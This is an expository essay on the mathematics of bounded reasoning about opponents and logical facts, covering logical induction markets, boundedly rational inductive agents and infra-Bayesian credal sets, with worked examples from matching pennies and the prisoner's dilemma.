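One law of probability says that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation. The law therefore requires logical omniscience, as the statistician I. J. Good had recognised by 1950. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the obvious repair, applying the law only once someone has proved that A implies B, leaves open what probabilities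 the reasoner should use before the proof.

The usual defence of the probability laws is that a reasoner who breaks them is exposed to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses for certain. Suppose the matcher will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the mismatcher plays heads, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the mismatcher plays tails. A bookmaker who sells the matcher both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whichever side the mismatcher plays.

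This defence fails for logical facts. Suppose the matcher prices both tickets at 50 cents, but the bookmaker has had time to run the mismatcher's code and knows that it plays tails. The bookmaker sells the matcher a ticket on heads. Since the code can't produce any other move, the ticket loses in every logically possible world, so this single bet is a Dutch book. Anyone who lacks a logical fact that the bookmaker knows is open to such a bet, so a careful forecast of 50% fails the test just as a reckless forecast does.

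*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) stresses that estimates made with bounded computation can't be expected to follow the laws of probability, because following them also takes computation. Good called such estimates "dynamic probabilities". Other philosophers, including Ian Hacking in 1967, wanted instead to keep the Dutch book test in a weaker form. A weaker test could forbid only losses that are easy to detect. It would rule out the loss on the pair of 60-cent tickets, which can be detected just by knowing that a coin shows one side or the other, but not the loss on the 50-cent ticket, which takes a million steps of computation to exploit.

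### Why updating on theorems is not enough

No computable probability distribution over sentences can be consistent with all the theorems of a theory as rich as arithmetic. This is a problem for a simpler plan, which is to start with a computable prior that respects "and", "or" and "not" and update it by Bayes' rule whenever someone proves a theorem.

No program can compute a coherent probability distribution over the sentences of arithmetic that gives the axioms probability 1. If one could, a program could go through all the sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, choosing one that had positive probability together with everything accepted so far. The accepted sentences would form a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic that a program could list, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

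A computable prior gives zero probability to all the truths of arithmetic taken together, and the probability it gives to a finite set of them can fall with each axiom or theorem added. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the probability Solomonoff's prior gives to the first $n$ axioms of arithmetic must shrink to zero as $n$ grows.

Suppose a sentence A starts at probability 1/2. The agent proves that if A is false, another claim B must be true. The prior probability of B given that A is false was only 1/10, so conditioning on this theorem removes nine tenths of the weight on A being false. The next theorem removes 99% of the remaining weight on A being true, and the one after that removes 99% of the remaining weight on A being false.

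| Theorems proved | Weight on A | Weight against A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.91 |

The swings can go on forever. If the prior had given the whole truth a weight of even 0.01, the total would never fall below 0.01 and the swings would die out. MIRI traces the oscillation to this failure of realizability, which also kept the posterior about the fair coin from settling. For a sentence about a single move, the swings end when the computation finishes, which is after the round is over.

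### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues instead treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent's probability for the sentence on day $n$ is the price at which it will buy or sell a share that day. Three things determine how well it does:

- A deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, the list $D_n$ for day $n$ might contain everything provable in at most $n$ characters.
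- Traders buy and sell. Each trader is a program that has a running time polynomial in $n$ (such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ steps) to produce its orders for day $n$, and the size of an order may depend on the prices so far, but only continuously.
- Plausible worlds are assignments of true and false that fit $D_n$ and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". They serve to value what a trader holds before anyone knows which sentences are true.

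Let $T_i$ be the trader's purchases on day $i$ together with the cash it paid, and let $W(\cdot)$ be the value of a portfolio in world $W$. A trader exploits the market if the set of numbers

$$\Bigl\{\,W\Bigl(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Bigr)\;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n\Bigr\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a bounded amount and can gain without bound. The logical induction criterion says that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a logical inductor.

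Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's largest plausible loss is $4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, the trader has made 50 cents on every share, so it is $500 ahead after 1,000 days and exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody has settled. If "the mismatcher plays heads in round 500" and "the mismatcher plays tails in round 500" each cost 40 cents, the trader can buy both for 80 cents. Once the deductive process has shown that the mismatcher always plays one side or the other, the pair is worth $1 in every plausible world.

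### How the algorithm sets its prices

The criterion would be of little use if no program could meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one that does, starting from an endless list of all polynomial-time traders. On day $n$ the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It runs the first $n$ traders on the list to get their orders.
2. It makes copies of each trader with loss limits of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Whenever an order could take a copy past its limit in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down.
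3. It combines the copies into one fund. The copy of trader $k$ with a limit of $b$ dollars enters at a scale of $2^{-k-b}$.
4. It searches for prices at which the fund can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars from the day's trades in any world, and publishes them.

The fourth step needs a fixed point, because the fund's orders depend on the prices. Let $p$ be the price of a sentence and $T(p)$ the number of shares the fund would buy at the current prices, with sales as negative numbers. The correction rule is

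$$p' = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ p + T(p))\bigr)$$

so that the price rises if the fund wants to buy and falls if it wants to sell. Since traders respond continuously to prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the fund makes no trade in a sentence unless it is buying at $1 or selling at nothing, and neither can earn money in any world. The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until one comes close enough.

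The fund's gains over all days add up to at most $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$ dollar. The copies can lose at most 2 dollars in total, which is the sum of their loss limits multiplied by the scales at which they enter. If a trader could exploit the market, the fund's share in that trader would eventually earn more than all the other copies could lose.

Suppose trader 3 never risks more than $2. The fund holds its copy of trader 3 with that limit at a scale of $2^{-5}$, or 1/32. The fund can't gain more than $1 in total, and its other copies can't lose more than $2, so this copy contributes at most $3. Trader 3 can never be more than 32 × $3 = $96 ahead, counting from the day it joins.

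### What the market learns about an opponent

Many properties of good reasoning follow from the criterion, because an agent that lacked one would offer some trader a steady profit. For example, the market can learn a pattern in an opponent's moves long before it could check the cases one by one. Suppose the mismatcher's program plays tails in every fifth round, but each round takes it twice as many steps as the one before. Checking round 500 would take about $2^{500}$ steps. A program can still quickly write down the sentences "the mismatcher plays tails in round $5n$", and each is a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ then approaches 1. If the price kept falling below 0.99, a trader could buy at those times, wait for the proofs, and make at least a cent on each share.

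When a sequence of sentences has no pattern to find, the market's prices approach the frequency of true sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if the proportion of true sentences tends to $p$ in every infinite subsequence that can be picked out using polynomial-time calculation and continuous functions of the prices. The prices of such sentences approach $p$. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If the mismatcher's moves look like tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the price of heads approaches 70 cents, even though the mismatcher is deterministic and the matcher has its code.

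These guarantees are weaker when moves come in long, unpredictable blocks. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence in which one hard-to-compute digit determines whether the first sentence is true, another determines the next 10, another the next 100, and so on. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for every sentence, but at the end of a long block almost all the sentences so far may have been true, or almost all false. For such sequences, the criterion guarantees only that the average error repeatedly comes close to zero. If the outcomes of earlier cases are available before the market has to price the next one, the average error converges to zero.

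An agent's own future beliefs are also computations too long to run today. A logical inductor comes to expect that its later price for a sentence will, on average, equal its present one. If the price is 60 cents now, it might give equal chances to prices of 90 and 30 cents next month, but it can't keep pricing sentences at 60 cents while expecting 70. It also learns to trust its later prices more than its present ones, so if it assumes that next month's price will be above 80 cents, it values the sentence at 80 cents or more. The same reasoning applies to an opponent that is a copy of the inductor and has already run for more days, since the copy's beliefs are the ones the inductor will have later.

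### A sentence about its own price

A market that can price every sentence must also price sentences about itself. One such sentence is "on day $n$, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If its price that day is 40 cents, it is true and worth $1, and if its price is 60 cents, it is false and worth nothing.

Suppose first that a trader may buy one share at any price below 0.5 and sell one at any other price. The correction rule then raises every price below 0.5 to 1 and lowers every other price to 0, so it leaves no price unchanged. A continuous trader can't switch so abruptly. It might buy one share up to 0.49, sell one from 0.51, and change steadily in between:

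$$T(p) = 100\,(0.5 - p) \qquad \text{for } 0.49 \le p \le 0.51$$

Here $T(0.5) = 0$, so 0.5 is a fixed point. Requiring continuity ensures that a fixed point exists, as allowing random answers does for a reflective oracle.

At exactly 50 cents the sentence is false. If the price were 50 cents every day, a trader that sold one share a day would make 50 cents each time, and its trades through the fund would push later prices slightly below 50 cents, where the sentences are true. Over many days the price approaches 50 cents, but it can be slightly above or below. If the proportion of true sentences converges, it converges to one half.

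A mismatcher can create this situation in a game by running the matcher's market and playing heads exactly when the price of "I play heads" is below 50 cents. Suppose the price is 0.4999. The matcher considers tails slightly more likely and plays it, expecting to gain 0.0002 points, but the mismatcher plays heads. If the price had been 0.5001, the matcher would have played heads and the mismatcher tails. The matcher loses every round, although its forecasts approach 50% and match the frequencies.

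An equal opponent can do this only if the market finishes early enough for the opponent to run it and still move. The example also shows that good prices don't guarantee good decisions. The criterion protects the market from traders that can't respond to tiny differences in price, but the mismatcher reads the exact price and responds to any difference. A matcher that tossed a fair coin would break even.

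### Running time and finite guarantees

The algorithm is far too slow to use. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes it as computable but inefficient. Much of the running time goes to trying out price lists. With only ten sentences and prices in steps of a tenth of a cent, there are about $10^{30}$ lists to consider, and the number of sentences grows as more traders join.

A cleverer search could not remove the problem entirely, because a logical inductor has to be slower than the traders that cannot exploit it. If one ran in polynomial time, a polynomial-time trader could calculate tomorrow's price for the sentence about its own price, then place a fixed order, buying if that price will be below 50 cents and selling otherwise. The rules allow this because an order that doesn't vary with the price counts as continuous. The trader would make at least 50 cents every time, and it would keep its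 risk bounded by waiting for each sentence to be settled before trading again. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter definition of efficient traders would give a faster but "dumber" inductor. Under either definition, two inductors of the same size are each too large to be a trader in the other's market.

The guarantees also concern only the long run. The prices for a learnable sequence eventually stay within a cent of the right values, but the theorems don't limit how long this takes. Someone could replace the prices for the first billion days with nonsense, and the market would still satisfy the criterion, because each trader could earn only a limited amount from them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* lists the lack of useful estimates of the required computation as one of the theory's main gaps. For two programs that play 365 rounds with a million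 steps each, logical induction describes what good beliefs would eventually look like, but it doesn't guarantee good beliefs by round 365.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, not even about which sentences to evaluate. An agent could use the market's prices to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, but it would then need prices for the outcomes of actions it won't take. Garrabrant has pointed out that this causes trouble because nothing ever tests those prices.

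### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the problem by judging an agent only on the rewards it receives. In each round, the agent chooses one of several options, states an estimate of the reward it will bring, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to do well in the current round and ignores effects on later ones.

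One example resembles matching pennies against a perfect predictor. Option $a_0$ pays 1/2. Option $a_1$ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses $a_0$ in this decision, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice. If it chose $a_0$, it would know that $a_1$ was worth 1, and if it chose $a_1$, it would know that $a_1$ was worth 0. In both cases the other option is worth more, so no such agent can choose the better option.

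A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) works with hypotheses about how to act. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects the hypothesis in that round if the promised reward is higher than the agent's own estimate.

It must not overestimate. If $e_t$ is its estimate in round $t$ and $r_t$ its reward, the average

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t)$$

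must not stay above zero by any fixed amount as $T$ grows.

The agent must also have evidence against any hypothesis that it keeps rejecting. To collect the evidence, it tests the hypothesis by following the recommendation in some rounds. If $M$ is the set of these rounds and $h_t$ the promise, the record of the hypothesis after $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t \in M,\ t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, this record must fall without limit over the rounds in which it does so.

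The hypothesis "take $a_0$ and expect 1/2" always predicts the reward correctly, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 1/2. Taking $a_1$ always gives a reward of 0, so the proportion of rounds in which the agent takes $a_0$ must approach 1, and the agent never has to work out what reward $a_1$ would have given.

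The same conditions also work against an opponent that looks random. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the agent can't tell in which rounds heads will win. The hypothesis "play heads and expect 0.49" gains about 0.01 per test, so after 1,000 tests it has gained about 10. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, or versions of it with 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the long run the agent wins at least half the rounds.

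The promises keep the agent from misjudging policies that it tests under unequal conditions. Suppose an agent chooses a number in each round and receives that number as its reward. One policy always takes the largest number, and another takes the smallest number above 1/2. If the agent tries the first policy only when the largest number is 0.4, and the second only when the choice is between 0.6 and 0.9, the second policy earns more even though it is worse. The first policy's promised reward is 0.4 in the first kind of round and 0.9 in the second. These promises are always accurate, and the agent has to match them.

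Researchers on learning algorithms usually measure regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by acting otherwise. In the example with $a_0$ and $a_1$, a deterministic agent that always takes $a_0$ has a regret of 1/2 per round, although it can't do better. An agent with a private coin can keep its regret low, but Oesterheld and colleagues object to making this a requirement of rationality. They give a problem in which an agent that chooses the first option with probability $p$ earns

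$$\frac14 + \frac p2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{4}$$

and has an expected regret of $p^2/4$. With $p = 1$ it earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. With $p = 0$ its regret is zero, but it earns only 0.25.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction each round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its balance if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose their money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance every round, which ensures the agent eventually tries it again.

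In the paper's example, hypothesis number $i$ receives an allowance of $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, which is about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, so its estimates are at most about 0.012 too high on average by then. This is a finite-time guarantee, unlike anything in the theory of logical induction, but it doesn't ensure that the agent has found a good strategy.

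Hypothesis 1,000 gets a millionth of the allowance that hypothesis 1 gets. If others keep outbidding it, it may need about $10^{217{,}000}$ rounds to save up for a bid of 0.5. Replacing $n$ by $\sqrt n$ in the formula for the allowance shortens the wait to about 60 billion rounds, but makes the bound on overestimation after 1,000 rounds about eight times looser. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify how best to use ten hours of computing on any given problem, and they require only good behaviour in the limit.

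The auction is cheap compared with logical induction. If the hypotheses may take on the order of $g(t)$ steps in round $t$, the agent needs only slightly more, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. However, it can't manage with the same order of running time as its hypotheses. If it could, one hypothesis would be able to calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it, which breaks the second condition. (The argument assumes that the agent often has a choice and estimates less than 1.)

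Two BRIAs of equal size are therefore slightly too large to be among each other's hypotheses. This matters less than it does for a Bayesian player, because the hypotheses only have to specify an action and the reward it will bring, not describe the opponent. The agents can satisfy both conditions without a grain of truth, and neither has to simulate the other.

### What two such agents can reach together

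Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about two BRIAs that play a game with each other again and again. A player's security level $s$ is the most it can guarantee itself with one fixed move. If $u(x, y)$ is its payoff when it plays $x$ and the other player plays $y$, then

$$s = \max_x \min_y u(x, y)$$

If a mixture of joint moves gives both players more than their security levels, then whatever hypotheses the two agents have to consider, there are BRIAs whose play converges to that mixture or to one as close to it as desired. Conversely, every BRIA that considers at least the simplest hypotheses earns at least its security level in the long run.

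In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 point by defecting, and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate. The proof constructs agents that randomise together over several kinds of round. The following probabilities are one possible choice. (Dividing the payoffs by 3 would put them in the required range.)

| Kind of round | Probability | Row's move and payoff | Column's move and payoff |
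|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.9 | cooperate, 2 | cooperate, 2 |
| Row tests cooperating | 0.025 | cooperate, 0 | defect, 3 |
| Row tests defecting | 0.025 | defect, 1 | defect, 1 |
| Column tests cooperating | 0.025 | defect, 3 | cooperate, 0 |
| Column tests defecting | 0.025 | defect, 1 | defect, 1 |

Each player earns 1.925 points on average and always estimates 1.5, so neither overestimates. The hypothesis "defect and expect 3" would be right in nine rounds out of ten, when the other player is cooperating. But Row tests it only in rounds where Column defects, so Row earns 1 and the hypothesis's record falls by 2 each time. This gives Row the evidence it needs to keep rejecting the hypothesis. Row does earn 3 by defecting when Column tests cooperation, but it doesn't count these rounds as tests, which the definition allows.

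Folk theorems for repeated games usually rely on threats, which work because the players care about later rounds. BRIAs care only about the current round, and here the other player's defections matter because they determine what each player learns about defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with standard regret-minimising methods, which converge to mutual defection in this game. They see BRIAs as a promising model of cooperation in one-shot dilemmas, and note that when the environment predicts the agent, BRIAs generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends.

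However, the theorem allows many other results. Two BRIAs playing the prisoner's dilemma, Row and Column, could both cooperate in 55% of rounds, with only Column defecting in the rest. Row would then average 1.1 points per round and Column 2.45. Both would still satisfy the criterion, so the criterion doesn't determine how equals divide what they gain by cooperating.

The criterion determines even less in matching pennies. If a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, no fixed move guarantees a player more than 0, so the security level is 0. Two BRIAs could settle into a pattern in which the matcher wins 90% of the rounds, although the mismatcher could win half of them by tossing a fair coin. For this to happen, the matcher must know when the mismatcher is testing a move and which move it is testing, so that every test fails. If the mismatcher chose its test moves with a generator that the matcher couldn't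 predict, about half the tests would succeed, and the mismatcher would have to raise its estimate, and therefore its earnings, to about 1/2.

Kalai and Lehrer's Bayesian players approach a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. BRIAs don't need this assumption, but they aren't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether the frequencies of BRIAs' moves converge to equilibria. Their own theorem shows that this can't hold for all BRIAs, because some converge to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which isn't an equilibrium. It could still hold for a narrower class, such as agents that run the auction. The cooperating pair in the proof share their random choices and have test schedules designed to fit together, so the theorem doesn't show what two agents built separately by different programmers would converge to.

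## Partial models of a larger or equal agent

An agent can know something true about another agent without being able to predict its moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, and his article of that name uses the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they couldn't predict them, but they knew that the machine would try to win and could forecast the result of a game better than the moves that led to it. As a program becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky can't predict the turns a friend will take while driving him to the airport, but he is confident that they will arrive.

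The passenger can plan around this forecast, but expecting to lose doesn't help Deep Blue's opponent choose a move. Between agents of comparable size, even the result may be uncertain. A player needs partial knowledge relevant to its own choice, such as a pattern in some of the opponent's moves.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world. Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy began publishing it in 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They argue that an agent in a world too complex for it to compute can still rely on properties of that world that are easy to compute. In one of their examples, every other bit of a sequence is 0, and an agent can learn and use this pattern without any theory of the remaining bits.

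A hypothesis of this kind is a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling in what it leaves open. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. If $\kappa$ is the set and $r(a,b)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $b$, the agent chooses

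$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{\nu \in \kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \nu}\,[\,r(a,b)\,]$$

For each action, the agent calculates the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, then takes the action whose lowest expected reward is highest. Kosoy (2024) notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that this rule has the same mathematical form as a game against an opponent. However, the opponent only represents caution about uncertainty that the agent can't quantify, and the agent doesn't have to believe that anyone is working against it.

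The sets are closed and convex, which means they include their limits and every average of the distributions in them. Including the averages is harmless because it never lowers the worst case.

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and the agent knows only that between 40% and 60% are red. A bet that pays $100 on red is worth $40 to it in the worst case, and so is the same bet on black. A Bayesian's values for the two bets must add up to $100. In experiments, people often value both bets on an urn of unknown composition below $50, which is consistent with valuing bets by their worst case but not with having a single prior. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, its bet is worth $50 whatever the urn contains. Randomising like this can therefore help an agent with a credal set, though it never helps a Bayesian.

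### Heads in even rounds

Suppose a win in matching pennies scores 1 and a loss scores 0. The matcher knows that the mismatcher always plays heads in even rounds, but knows nothing about its moves in odd rounds. The matcher's hypothesis is the set of all opponents that fit this description, including those that calculate for a million steps before each odd round.

In even rounds the matcher plays heads and wins. If it plays heads with probability $p$ in an odd round, its worst-case payoff is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. The guaranteed average is therefore

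$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.75$$

No policy can guarantee more, because the mismatcher might toss a fair coin in odd rounds. To carry out its policy, the matcher needs a coin and one bit of memory to tell odd rounds from even ones, however large the mismatcher is.

A Bayesian matcher also has to assign probabilities to the odd rounds. Suppose it treats them as tosses of a coin of unknown bias, as Nachbar's players did, and plays the more frequent side. A mismatcher that keeps the same count and plays the opposite side wins every odd round. The Bayesian then averages 0.5, although it expected at least 0.75. If its prior instead treated the odd rounds as fair tosses, it would be indifferent between heads and tails. It might then toss a coin, but its decision rule gives it no reason to prefer this to always playing heads, which the mismatcher could exploit.

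The matcher's guarantee depends on how much its hypothesis leaves open:

| Hypothesis about the mismatcher | Highest guaranteed average |
|---|---|
| Any move in any round | 0.5 |
| In even rounds, heads with probability at least 0.98 | 0.74 |
| In even rounds, always heads | 0.75 |
| In even rounds, always heads; in odd rounds, heads with probability at least 0.85 | 0.925 |

The first hypothesis is true of every opponent that can't foresee the matcher's coin tosses, so two players of equal size can both hold it about each other. Neither has to include the other's strategy among its hypotheses, so the regress behind the grain of truth problem doesn't arise. The payoffs in each round add up to 1, so if each player secures an average of a half, neither can get more. That average is better than the security level of 0 that boundedly rational inductive agents have in this game.

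### Why updating has to include what did not happen

A Bayesian can forget about events that didn't occur. An agent with a credal set can't always do this, as Diffractor and Vanessa show with an example. A fair coin lands, the agent sees it and calls "heads" or "tails", and it then receives a reward. It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them:

- In COPY, it gets 1 if its call matches the coin and 0 otherwise.
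- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it calls. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for calling tails and 0 for calling heads.

An agent that doesn't randomise and chooses its whole plan before the toss should call tails when the coin lands tails, since this is better in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. If it also calls tails when the coin lands heads, it expects 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If it calls heads when the coin lands heads, it expects 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The better plan is to call tails every time, because its expected payoff is then at least 0.5 in both cases.

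Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately by Bayes' rule. Heads had probability 1/2 in both environments, so neither becomes less plausible. Calling heads is now worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while calling tails is worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both calls have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

The agent has lost track of what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That branch contributes $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ to its expected reward in COPY and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ in REVERSE HEADS. Including these amounts restores the original comparison:

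| Call after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tails | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

A Bayesian would add the same number to the value of every option, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Here the number differs between the two environments, so it can change which one is the worst case.

To keep this information, the theory replaces each probability distribution in the set with a pair $(m, b)$. The first part, $m$, gives weights to possible histories, and these weights need not add up to 1. The second part, $b$, is the expected reward from branches that the agent has already left. When the agent observes $o$, each pair becomes

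$$m' = m \text{ restricted to histories that include } o, \qquad b' = b + \sum_{h \text{ without } o} m(h)\,r(h)$$

where $r(h)$ is the reward in history $h$ under the agent's plan. The value of the plan is the lowest total of $b$ and the expected reward under $m$ for any pair in the set. An update only moves some of the reward from one part of this total to the other. The total stays the same, so a plan that was best before the observation is still best afterwards, a property called dynamic consistency. The agent can then rescale all the pairs together, but it can't rescale each one separately without losing information about how likely each had made the observation.

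The right choice after heads now depends on what the agent would have done after tails. If it had mistakenly committed to calling heads after tails, that branch would be worth 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Calling heads after heads would then guarantee 0.25, while calling tails would guarantee nothing, so the agent should call heads.

The problem remains even if the agent can randomise. With a private source of randomness, it could guarantee 0.625 by calling heads with probability 1/4 after the coin lands heads and always calling tails after it lands tails. If it updated each environment separately, it would call heads with probability 1/2 after heads, which guarantees only 0.5.

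In the even-and-odd example, the extra information makes no difference. The mismatcher's options in each odd round don't depend on what happened earlier, so the worst case in one branch never limits the worst case in another. The information matters when one unknown fact affects several branches.

### Opponents that have predicted the agent

Infra-Bayesianism can also represent an opponent that has correctly predicted the agent's policy. This takes some care, because environments in the theory respond only to the agent's past actions, and this opponent responds to actions the agent has not yet taken.

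Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the opponent moves first, unseen, and makes whichever move it predicts the agent will make. The agent considers a set of two environments, each with a fixed prediction. In one the opponent has predicted cooperation and cooperated, and in the other it has predicted defection and defected. If the agent's action contradicts the prediction, the agent receives an infinite reward, which Diffractor and Vanessa call Nirvana.

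If the agent cooperates, it gets 2 points in the first environment and an infinite reward in the second, so its worst case is 2. If it defects, it gets an infinite reward in the first and 1 point in the second, so its worst case is 1. It therefore cooperates. The infinite reward doesn't have to exist, because it only keeps environments with false predictions from being the worst case.

This simple version needs changes to work in general, and it fails for policies that randomise. An agent that cooperated with probability 0.99 would have some chance of an infinite reward in both environments, so its worst-case expected reward would be infinite. A variant in which Nirvana gives 1 point in every later round is mathematically neater but covers fewer problems.

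### Learning which partial model is true

The matcher knew from the start that the mismatcher plays heads in even rounds, but an agent usually has to learn which partial hypotheses in a class hold. Kosoy studied this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and observes what happens. Each hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ to every arm $x$. In each round, an adversary may choose any distribution in the true hypothesis's set for the chosen arm, and its choice may depend on all earlier rounds.

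Regret here is the reward that the learner loses because it didn't know the true hypothesis $h^*$ from the start. Over $T$ rounds it is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Bigr], \qquad V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r]$$

The comparison is with $V^*$, the highest reward that knowing $h^*$ would guarantee. In the even-and-odd example, $V^*$ is 1.5 if one decision covers two rounds.

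In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined, but nobody can predict how they divide them. A hypothesis specifies the total and leaves the division open. For this problem, Kosoy's algorithm has a regret of at most $\sqrt T$ over $T$ days, up to constants and logarithmic factors, so the bound on average regret per day shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$.

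The bound requires a linear structure. For a fixed arm, the hypothesis has to limit the possible distributions through equations that are linear in the probabilities and also linear in the unknown parameters. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, improved the bound for finite sets of actions and outcomes to

$$\tilde O\Bigl(Z\,\bigl(\tfrac{1}{s} + 1\bigr)\,R\,\sqrt{W T}\Bigr)$$

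where the tilde indicates that logarithmic factors are left out. $Z$ is the number of dimensions of the hypothesis space, and $W$ is the number of dimensions of the space in which the equations take their values. $R$ measures how badly conditioned the equations are, and $s$ is the sine of an angle between the hypothesis's set and the boundary of the set of all distributions. The earlier bound had $Z^2$ where this one has $Z$. Neither depends on the number of actions or outcomes.

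Appel and Kosoy's learner forecasts with a market somewhat like the one in logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, which bets only when the market's forecast is outside the set of forecasts its hypothesis allows. The bettor for "always heads in even rounds" bets if the market puts heads at 0.8 in an even round, but it never bets in odd rounds because its hypothesis allows any forecast for them. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor whose hypothesis is true profits from the market's errors, so large errors can't continue indefinitely.

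With 1,000 hypotheses, the market's squared errors relative to a true hypothesis have a 99% chance of totaling at most about 12.2 over any number of rounds fixed in advance. Appel and Kosoy measure errors by the Hellinger distance, which gives a forecast of 0.8 a squared error of about 0.106 when the event is certain to happen. So, with the same 99% probability, the market puts heads at 0.8 or lower in at most about 115 even rounds.

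A forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still overestimate an action's reward. Suppose the hypothesis is that the reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. A separate, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards, which limits this error too. The learner then chooses actions by balancing expected reward against what it would learn about the hypotheses.

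Appel and Kosoy also cover decisions that consist of several steps. Their learner plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, in a world with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and an adversary chooses each next state and reward from a set that depends on the current state and action. They prove a regret bound of

$$\tilde O\bigl(H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T}\bigr)$$

The earlier bound for this setting grew as $T^{2/3}$. The new one assumes that the adversary can always keep the expected reward for the rest of an episode at or below 1. With ten steps, ten states and two actions, the new bound is about $447\sqrt T$, again without constants and logarithms. This is more than one point per episode until about 200,000 episodes have passed, so the bound doesn't limit the loss in shorter runs.

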